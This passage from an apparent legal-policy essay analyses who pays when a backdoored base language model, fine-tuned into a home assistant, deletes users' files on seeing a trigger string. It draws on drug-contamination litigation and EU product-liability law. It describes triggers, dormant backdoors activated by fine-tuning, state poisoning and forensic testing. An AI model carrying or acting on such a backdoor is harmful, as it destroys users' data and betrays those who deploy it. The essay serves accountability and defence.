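Federal drug law also protects some innocent sellers. Under section 333, a seller who received a drug in good faith avoids the basic criminal penalties, up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, by producing a signed guaranty from the supplier that the drug was not adulterated. The Court in *Dotterweich* observed that a guaranty would protect everyone involved in the shipment, but Dotterweich did not have one. The Court left open what happens when a seller with a guaranty puts its own label on the goods, as Birch does.

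Another exception protects anyone who merely receives goods and passes them on in good faith, unless they refuse to give officials the supplier's name and any delivery documents. This would be a sensible rule for hosting sites, because a site would have to help investigators trace the poisoner to keep its protection.

These exceptions do not protect anyone who means to defraud or mislead. Knowingly adulterating a drug in a way likely to cause serious harm can bring up to 20 years in prison. A guaranty also does not stop a patient from suing for compensation. Officials explained in GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2011) that motive does not affect whether a drug is adulterated, so the law applied to the unidentified people who adulterated heparin even if they only wanted money.

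### Whether a guaranty would work for models

Lawmakers could copy this system by penalising firms that sell backdoored products unless their supplier had guaranteed that the base model contained no planted behaviour. This could encourage firms to collect guarantees instead of testing. Once Birch had Arden's signed guarantee, a clean test would add nothing to its protection, while a suspicious result could mean it was no longer acting in good faith. FDA's *Letter of Guaranty for a Product's Intended Food-Contact Use* (2007) notes that many manufacturers already supply such letters to their clients. A buyer can easily file one without asking what tests support it.

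Two other drug rules reduce this danger. Under the U.S. Code, giving a false guaranty is an offence unless the signer relied on a similar guaranty from its own supplier. A similar rule for models would give Arden a reason to screen the model before signing. A drug maker must also run its own identity test, even if it has a guaranty. Likewise, a guaranty for a model should protect Birch only if it had checked the hash and run any available scans that take little effort.

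A dishonest Arden would readily sign the guaranty, but it would still make prosecution easier, because the prosecutor could show that Arden's statement was false without proving who planted the backdoor.

It is less clear who could sign for a free download. Under FDA's *Food and Drug Guaranty* (1980), the signer must live in the United States and must be the person who supplied the goods, though a foreign manufacturer's American agent may sign. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 21* suggests either attaching the promise to an invoice or bill of sale, or making a continuing promise to a named customer. Arden sent Birch no invoice and may not know that Birch exists. The hosting site delivered the file, but its operators do not know how Arden trained the model.

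Guarantees would therefore probably come with paid versions. Arden could charge for a guarantee, or an intermediary, such as Fireworks AI in Cursor's case, could sign one. The fees could help pay for testing, but firms that took the free version would have no protection.

Under the same regulations, a guaranty lapses if the goods become adulterated after delivery. This rule would not matter if the backdoor already worked in Arden's file. But if Birch's fine-tuning had activated a dormant backdoor, Arden could argue that the model was sound on delivery and that its guaranty had lapsed.

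### Whether Arden answers for its employee

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. Courts are more reluctant to apply this rule when the employee was trying to hurt the employer. In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of a grudge against the company. His job had given him access to the data, but in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

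American courts also tend to excuse the employer if the employee did not intend to serve it. Under that approach, Arden would not be liable for an engineer who planted the backdoor out of spite, unless Arden was itself careless. It might be liable for one who thought that secretly collecting customers' data would help the company. German law lets an employer avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, while French law makes liability much harder to avoid.

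The American rules on free drug samples contain a useful compromise. A drug company can face civil penalties after a court convicts one of its sales representatives of illegally selling samples. Under the U.S. Code, the conviction does not count against a company that diligently ran an independent audit and security system and still could not reasonably have detected the crime. This exception does not apply if the representative was a supervisor. A similar rule would reward Arden for checking its staff while keeping it responsible for the people who run the checks.

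The households do not need any of these rules if Arden is strictly liable to them. But whether Arden owes the 20 businesses anything could depend on these rules.

### A government as the poisoner

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of advanced AI systems. They rank criminals lower, because criminals can make money more easily by stealing data or demanding ransoms. A state could poison text on the web, recruit one of Arden's employees, alter a copy of the model or order Arden to plant the backdoor.

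The victims would have almost no chance of recovering money from a foreign state. They would have to prove which state was responsible and overcome the immunity that usually protects states from lawsuits in other countries' courts. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a man living in Maryland claimed that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. An American appeals court dismissed the case because the exception to immunity he relied on applies only when the entire wrong happens in the United States, and part of this one had happened abroad. A court in another country might be more willing to hear such a case, but victims who won would still have to collect the money from the state. Banerjee and Aarne note that a state caught tampering with a model could face diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions, but these would not restore the victims' files.

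The poisoner's skill also affects whether Arden was careless. Reasonable care does not require a company to defeat a determined intelligence service. But if Arden let any employee change the training data without a record, the fact that a spy did so would not excuse the company.

If its own government ordered the backdoor, Arden might also invoke Article 11(1)(d) of the European Union's Directive, which exempts a company from liability for a defect caused by the product's compliance with legal requirements. The article does not specify whose laws count. A European court would probably not let a secret foreign order defeat European consumers' claims, since the defence makes more sense for public rules about how to build a product. Birch could not use the defence, because no law required it to build on Arden's model.

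## Proving the cause and dividing the loss

To win against Birch, a household that has lost its photographs has to show that the assistant on its own computer contained a backdoor, and that the backdoor activated and deleted the files. To make Arden pay as well, somebody has to show that the backdoor was already in the base model when Birch downloaded it. Many claims over contaminated drugs have failed on similar points. A model can leave better evidence than a pill, but only if somebody preserves that evidence.

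### Tracing a drug to its maker

Contaminated and clean heparin were in use at the same time, so patients had to show whose product they had received. *Pretrial Order Number 21* (2010), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, set out a timetable that the two sides had agreed. After receiving a completed fact sheet from the companies, most plaintiffs had 90 days to hand over everything they had that identified the product. The order did not define how much evidence was enough. If a hospital had not recorded the lot number, a patient might have had no way to prove whose product it was.

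Valsartan patients had a harder task, because they took the drug for years and pharmacies could switch between makers. Early on, the US District Court for the District of New Jersey (2020), which manages the federal suits, required plaintiffs to disclose what they knew about their pills before the companies answered plaintiffs' questions. In August 2020 the court approved questionnaires to trace each patient's pills back through the supply chain. Pharmacies answered first, then wholesalers, pill makers, and makers of the active ingredient. Each company had to give lot numbers, name its trading partners, disclose any tests for NDMA and related chemicals, and report whether any of the drug still existed. Wholesalers could answer "Cannot Determine", which could leave a gap in the chain.

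Such gaps can end a case. According to *Valsartan Lawsuit* (2026), an analysis by the legal software company Tavrn, a March 2025 court order lets the companies notify a plaintiff of missing identification. The plaintiff then has 30 days to supply documents, and the companies can eventually ask the judge to dismiss the claim.

Birch's customers have an easier task because every copy of a given version is identical. A customer needs to show only which version was installed on the day of the loss. But the software updates itself, so the version that deleted the files may be gone from the computer a week later. Birch should therefore keep a copy of every version it releases, with its hash and release date.

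### The valsartan trial that never began

Even after identifying the product, a claimant must show that it caused the harm. The first valsartan injury trial was to concern a man who started taking the drug in about September 2016, learned in August 2018 that he had liver cancer, and died in March 2020. He also had cirrhosis, fatty liver disease, diabetes and obesity, all of which raise the risk of this cancer. According to O'Toole Scrivo's *New Jersey District Court Excludes Unreliable Plaintiff Expert Testimony* (2026), his side's medical expert tried to separate these causes, testifying that without the NDMA he would not have developed cancer until about April 2023.

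On 10 November 2025, Judge Renée Bumb excluded her testimony as "speculative, result-oriented, and unscientific". The expert had not properly ruled out his other illnesses, and she could not say how much NDMA it takes to cause this cancer. Both sides agreed the case could not continue without her. Bumb gave judgment to the manufacturers and dismissed the claims against the distributors.

The expert had relied partly on two studies that found a small increase in liver cancer among valsartan users. If a drug multiplies the risk of a disease by R, it accounts for a share (R − 1)/R of the cases among its users, so R has to exceed 2 before a typical user's cancer is more likely than not to have come from the drug. Alexander (2025), writing on a blog that favours drug companies, gives figures that put this share at about 11% in one study and 14% in the other, so R was about 1.12 and 1.16. These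 figures are averages, and this patient's remaining pills apparently contained far more NDMA than the FDA's limit, but his expert could not show how much difference that made.

The same calculation favours Birch's customers. Suppose 2,100 of them encountered the string and the backdoor deleted the files of 420. Another 1% of the group, or 21 people, would have lost files anyway through disk failures and mistakes. The backdoor then raised the risk from 1% to 21%, so R is 21 and the backdoor accounts for about 95% of the losses. A customer with a failing disk might still face a dispute over the cause, but most would not need an expert to weigh one cause against another.

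#### How the ingredient maker and the pill makers have fared

The November ruling ended only one case. It did not decide whether NDMA in valsartan can cause cancer at all, and in 2022 the court had let the plaintiffs' experts testify on that question. The US Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 1,417 of the 1,632 suits ever filed as still pending on 3 August 2026. The next four test cases all name the ingredient maker Huahai as the first defendant, according to the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Order Establishing Amended Case Management Schedule for Wave 2 Bellwether Cases* (2025).

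The settlements so far compensate people and insurers who paid for the drugs, not patients with cancer. Tavrn puts three of them at about $15.3 million in total, mostly from Hetero, which made both the ingredient and the pills. The US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026) expressly excludes injury claims from the Hetero settlement and sets a final hearing for 30 June 2026. All three companies deny wrongdoing, according to *Case Information*, the settlement website's summary.

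Huahai has fared worst in the litigation. In May 2024 a court official penalised it for withholding documents and failing to produce its president for questioning. The order allows a future jury to infer that Huahai knew about the contamination. Huahai called the sanctions too harsh, Law360 reported. Teva and Torrent, which sold pills made with Huahai's ingredient, persuaded Bumb to modify a related order, and Teva also won part of its case before trial.

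The Illinois heparin court treated Baxter's product as defective no matter how well Baxter had tested it, so Tavrn goes too far in concluding that most of the risk falls on ingredient makers and that pill makers are liable only if they failed to check properly. By mid-June 2026, Huahai, Teva and Torrent had not settled and no jury had returned a verdict, so the valsartan cases do not yet show how an American court would divide an injury claim between a supplier and its customers.

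### What logs and saved copies can prove

| What the claimant has to show | Useful evidence | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| This copy contained the backdoor | The installed version's number, and Birch's saved copy of that version | An update has replaced the file |
| The backdoor activated | A log of what the assistant read, what the model wrote and what the program did next | The customer deleted the files |
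| The backdoor came from Arden | Arden's original file, and Birch's training data | Birch's training created or activated it |

A log of the model's output alone does not prove that the model deleted the files because, as Tanveer points out, the surrounding program can refuse to run a correctly formatted command. The log should therefore show that the program accepted the command and that the files disappeared immediately afterwards. Birch also has to store the log where the model cannot reach it, since a backdoor that deletes a customer's files could delete the log too.

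An investigator who has the log can repeat the event on a spare computer. Because the backdoor works only one time in five, a single harmless run proves little. A better test is to give the saved version the customer's original task 100 times with the original page and 100 times with the same page without the string. If the assistant deletes files in about 20 of the first 100 runs and none of the others, chance is not a plausible explanation.

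The investigator can then try the same string on Arden's original model. If only Birch's version responds, Birch's saved training data may show whether Birch introduced the backdoor or activated a dormant one. Arden cannot easily destroy the main evidence, the original model, because thousands of strangers may have copies.

A model's origin is harder to trace when it has passed through several firms. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that public documents omit private deals, so the map could suggest where Birch's supplier got its model but not prove it. Comparing the models' weights may be more useful. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so an expert can sometimes identify a renamed model's parent this way. A record of which models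 descend from Arden's would also help investigators warn the customers of other affected products.

### Disclosure and presumptions in EU law

Households will not have most of this evidence. Under Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The recitals extend this to documents the defendant would have to create. A court can also require a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, so Birch might have to explain millions of lines of logs rather than just hand them over. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees Arden's training records. Birch can likewise ask to examine a household's computer.

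The disclosure rules apply only between a claimant and a defendant, and leave disclosure by third parties to national law. A household that sues only Birch therefore cannot use Article 9 to obtain Arden's records, although it may not need them.

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

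- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. An assistant that deletes a family's photographs while looking up a recipe is similar, if the family can show that the assistant deleted them. The recitals also treat a missing logging function as a breach of a safety rule if the law requires products to have that function. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to record relevant internal activity, including changes to data, but only from December 2027. Until then, Birch would not trigger this presumption merely by selling an assistant without logs.

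If a household proves the defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Deleted files are typical of a backdoor that deletes files. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the household needs to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works.

Birch can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the customer's disk failed or that the assistant was switched off at the time. No court has tested the rules yet. They are stronger than the American sanction against Huahai in one respect, because a European court must presume the defect unless the company disproves it, while an American jury may choose whether to draw the inference. The valsartan claim might still have failed under these rules, because the patient's family would have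 had to show that the drug was a likely cause of his cancer, and the studies gave little support for that.

The presumptions are also less useful against Arden. They can establish that Birch's assistant was defective without showing which company's work caused the defect. To hold Arden liable, a household must connect the defect to Arden's component. Birch faces the same problem when it seeks recourse, and it may not be able to rely on the presumptions at all, since they exist to help people claiming compensation for damage from a defective product. Its best argument would be that it took over the households' rights by paying them, if national law allows that.

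### When nobody can identify the source

Courts have sometimes let victims recover without identifying the company that harmed them. The leading case is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 decision of the Supreme Court of California. Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not show whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would owe damages in proportion to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Many American courts have refused to follow the decision.

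A similar problem could arise with models. Suppose Birch's assistant sends each task to one of three base models, and its logs do not show which model handled the task that went wrong. Arden's model handles 60% of tasks, and the other two handle 25% and 15%. Under the *Sindell* approach, the three developers would owe €360,000, €150,000 and €90,000 of the households' €600,000 loss.

Dividing the loss by market share would be unfair if only Arden's model had a backdoor, because the other two developers would be paying €240,000 for a danger they had not created. It would be better to test all three models with the trigger. Market-share liability suited the DES cases because every company's drug carried the same danger, so each company had probably harmed people in rough proportion to its sales. It also suits a less common backdoor case, in which all three developers trained on the same poisoned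 public dataset and all three models respond to the same string.

In 1992 the Dutch Supreme Court took a different approach to DES, allowing a victim to claim her whole loss from any company that had sold the drug at the relevant time, unless that company proved it had not caused her injury. This protects the victim better, but it puts more of the loss on whichever company she can find. Birch's customers can recover from Birch without either approach, because it is liable for its assistant whichever component failed. But Birch might need one of them to recover from a developer.

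### Dividing the households' €600,000

Suppose Arden released its model after 9 December 2026, as part of its business, and neither company has a defence. Under Article 12 of the Directive, the two companies are jointly liable, so the households can claim the full €600,000 from either. They sue Birch, which is in the EU and has their contact details, and Birch pays.

Birch can then seek recourse from Arden under Article 14, which leaves the division to national law. A court would probably consider how the defect arose, what each company could have prevented, and whether either was careless. Suppose it assigns 70% to Arden, because the backdoor was in Arden's file, and 30% to Birch, because Birch let the assistant delete whole folders without asking. Birch recovers €420,000 and bears the remaining €180,000. If the households had sued Arden instead, Arden would have paid €600,000 and recovered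 €180,000 from Birch, so the final division would be the same.

The result is very different if Arden does not pay:

| Arden's situation | Households receive | Birch recovers | Birch bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable and able to pay | €600,000 | €420,000 | €180,000 |
| Excluded as a free, non-commercial supplier | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |
| A small developer protected by a waiver | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |
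| Liable, but unreachable abroad | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |
| Bankrupt, with nothing left | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |

Joint liability protects the households in all five cases, but only while Birch is solvent. It also makes Birch, not its customers, bear the risk that Arden will disappear. This is reasonable because Birch, unlike the households, chose Arden's model and could have chosen one from a company with assets in Europe.

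Some of these outcomes are less absolute than the table suggests. Even if Arden is excluded as a free supplier, Birch may have a claim under national law if Arden was careless. A bankrupt Arden might pay its creditors 5% of what it owes, which would give Birch €21,000. If Arden is abroad, Birch may have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. If that costs €100,000 and has an even chance of success, the attempt is worth €110,000 on average (0.5 × €420,000 − €100,000), but it would lose money on average if the claim were a quarter of the size.

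#### The waiver for small developers

According to the recitals, letting small developers obtain a waiver of recourse is meant to support innovation, and the manufacturer of the whole product is still liable to the victim.

This rule can matter for language models because a company with fewer than 50 staff could plausibly raise the money to train one. Arden's model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. A modern graphics processor can manage roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the training would take about 500,000 processor-hours, or €1 million at €2 an hour. A fine-tuner that accepts such a waiver should treat the supplier's share of the risk as part of the model's price.

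#### Importers and representatives

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, as Arden is, the Directive also makes the importer of its defective product or component liable, as well as any representative it has appointed in the EU for tasks under EU law. Birch can seek recourse against these companies as well as against Arden.

This helps only if such a company exists. If a European firm had bought the model from Arden and resold it to Birch, it might be the importer. But Birch downloaded the weights directly. Arden may have placed them on the EU market itself by offering them to European developers, or Birch may count as the importer, in which case Birch would have nobody new to pursue. The AI Act requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, but it exempts some openly licensed models. The companies in the valsartan suits were easier to reach because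 most of the foreign manufacturers had American subsidiaries, according to *In re Valsartan, Losartan*, the court's opinion on the class claims.

#### Deadlines

A household has three years to sue after it knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Its claim also expires ten years after the product went on the market, even if the backdoor has only just activated. A longer limit of 25 years applies to personal injuries that are slow to appear, but not to lost files.

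The ten-year period can end earlier for Arden than for Birch. If Arden released its model in 2027 and Birch launched its assistant in 2032, a household that lost its files in 2038 could sue Birch but not Arden. Birch's ability to seek recourse from Arden would then depend on national law.

#### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a particular loss. Birch has none from Arden because it neither paid Arden nor negotiated with it. A company that sold Birch access to the same model might offer one, but suppliers often cap indemnities at the fees they have received. If Birch paid €30,000 a year and the indemnity were capped at that amount, it would cover 5% of the households' claims. Unlike recourse under the Directive, a good indemnity can also cover Birch's payments to business customers and its own lost sales.

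Liability insurance is more useful if Arden is bankrupt or unreachable, because the insurer pays without waiting for recourse against Arden. Insurance also changes who brings claims. A home insurer that reimburses a family can take over the family's rights under the Directive and pursue Birch, and Birch's insurer may then pursue Arden.

A shared base model is hard to insure, as the invented figures used to assess testing show. If one base model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the household claims cost an average of €600 per product, which looks manageable. For an insurer covering 500 products built on Arden's model, the average cost is €300,000. The insurer will almost certainly pay nothing, but if the model has a backdoor, it may have to pay €300 million. It would have to limit how many customers it covered with the same base model, so it would need to know where each customer's model came from.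 The European Commission must report by December 2030 on whether companies can get product liability insurance.

### The businesses' €1,000,000

The Directive does not cover the 20 businesses, so they must rely on contract or negligence under national law, and the results vary between countries. German law shows how their claims could succeed and what could stop them.

Their contracts with Birch are the obvious place to start. German courts generally treat subscription software as rented. Someone who rents out a thing is liable for defects it had from the start, even without fault, so this rule would probably cover an inherited backdoor. However, a supplier can exclude this liability in its standard terms, and many do. If Birch sold the software outright, it would owe damages unless it proved that it was not at fault. A seller is not normally responsible for its supplier's fault, so Birch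 might avoid damages by showing that it had made sensible checks.

A contract may also limit compensation. Suppose each business paid €500 a year and Birch's terms cap compensation at one year's fees. Together the businesses would receive €10,000, or 1% of their loss. German courts do not let a company use standard terms to escape liability for gross negligence, and they restrict other exclusions even between businesses. The businesses would therefore have good reason to argue that giving an assistant unlimited power to delete files was grossly negligent.

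American customers would probably also examine what Birch had promised. In March 2024, the court in the valsartan litigation found a genuine dispute over whether pill makers had guaranteed their drug's purity by listing it as "valsartan" with the FDA. A business might similarly argue that advertising an assistant as a safe way to organise files guaranteed its safety.

Negligence lets the businesses sue Arden, with which they have no contract. German law is unusually helpful to them because of a 1968 case. A vet had vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest, but the vaccine contained live virus and more than 4,000 birds died. The farmer could not show what had gone wrong in the factory. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that once a victim proves that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. The farmer was running a business,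 so the rule is not limited to consumers.

The 20 businesses could use this rule against Arden if they proved that the backdoor was in the model when Arden released it. Arden would then have to show that it had controlled access to its training data and filtered the data properly. If Arden could show this, perhaps because a skilled outsider had defeated reasonable precautions, the businesses would lose. Some German courts have treated deleting data from someone's disk as damage to the disk, which helps the businesses avoid the restrictions on purely financial loss. But a court could reduce compensation for a business that kept no backups.

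If a court found both companies negligent and again divided the loss 70/30, Arden would bear €700,000 of the businesses' loss and Birch €300,000. If neither was negligent and Birch's cap was valid, the businesses would bear €990,000. They can prepare for such a loss better than households can, by keeping backups, insuring their data or paying Birch for a higher cap.

If the businesses win, the households could also lose money. Suppose nothing can be recovered from Arden, Birch has €800,000 left and no insurance, and a court orders Birch to pay both groups in full, a total of €1.6 million. Birch goes bankrupt. If all its creditors rank equally, each receives half of what it is owed, and the households get €300,000 instead of €600,000.

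### A fund for losses that nobody pays

Article 8(5) of the Directive lets member states compensate victims through a fund when no company is liable or the liable companies are bankrupt. Under the article, the money should preferably not come from public revenue, which suggests a levy on the industry.

The United States has run a fund of this kind for vaccines since 1988, and it has paid out more than $5 billion. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market, and Congress feared shortages. It placed a tax on each dose to finance the fund, now 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. A victim does not have to prove a defect or carelessness. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after the vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. In return, victims must apply to the programme before they can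 sue a manufacturer, and the law restricts what they can sue for afterwards.

The official list would be a good model for backdoors. Once investigators had confirmed that a particular version deleted files in response to a known string, a fund could pay anyone who lost files while running that version. Households would not each need an expert, so a €1,500 claim would be worth making.

Paying for the fund would be harder. Vaccine injuries are rare and fairly steady, so the tax can match the claims. Suppose 500 products each have 50,000 customers, and a levy of 5 cents per customer raises €1.25 million. If all 500 products contained the same backdoor, households would lose €300 million. Even if the sellers paid 90% of that, the remaining €30 million would be 24 times what the levy raised. The fund would need government backing or a limit on what it paid out after a single event.

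A fund that paid every victim and shielded the companies from lawsuits, as the vaccine programme largely does, would also give Arden less reason to screen its models and Birch less reason to restrict its assistant. Congress accepted that trade-off to keep essential vaccines available, but home-computer assistants do not justify it. A fund for backdoors should pay only after victims have failed to recover their losses from the companies, and should then take over their claims in case Arden's assets or the poisoner are found later.

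A fund limited in this way would be worth having for households. In the bankruptcy example, it would pay them the missing €300,000. The case for including the businesses is weaker, because they can buy insurance and negotiate with Birch, and their larger claims would use up the money sooner.
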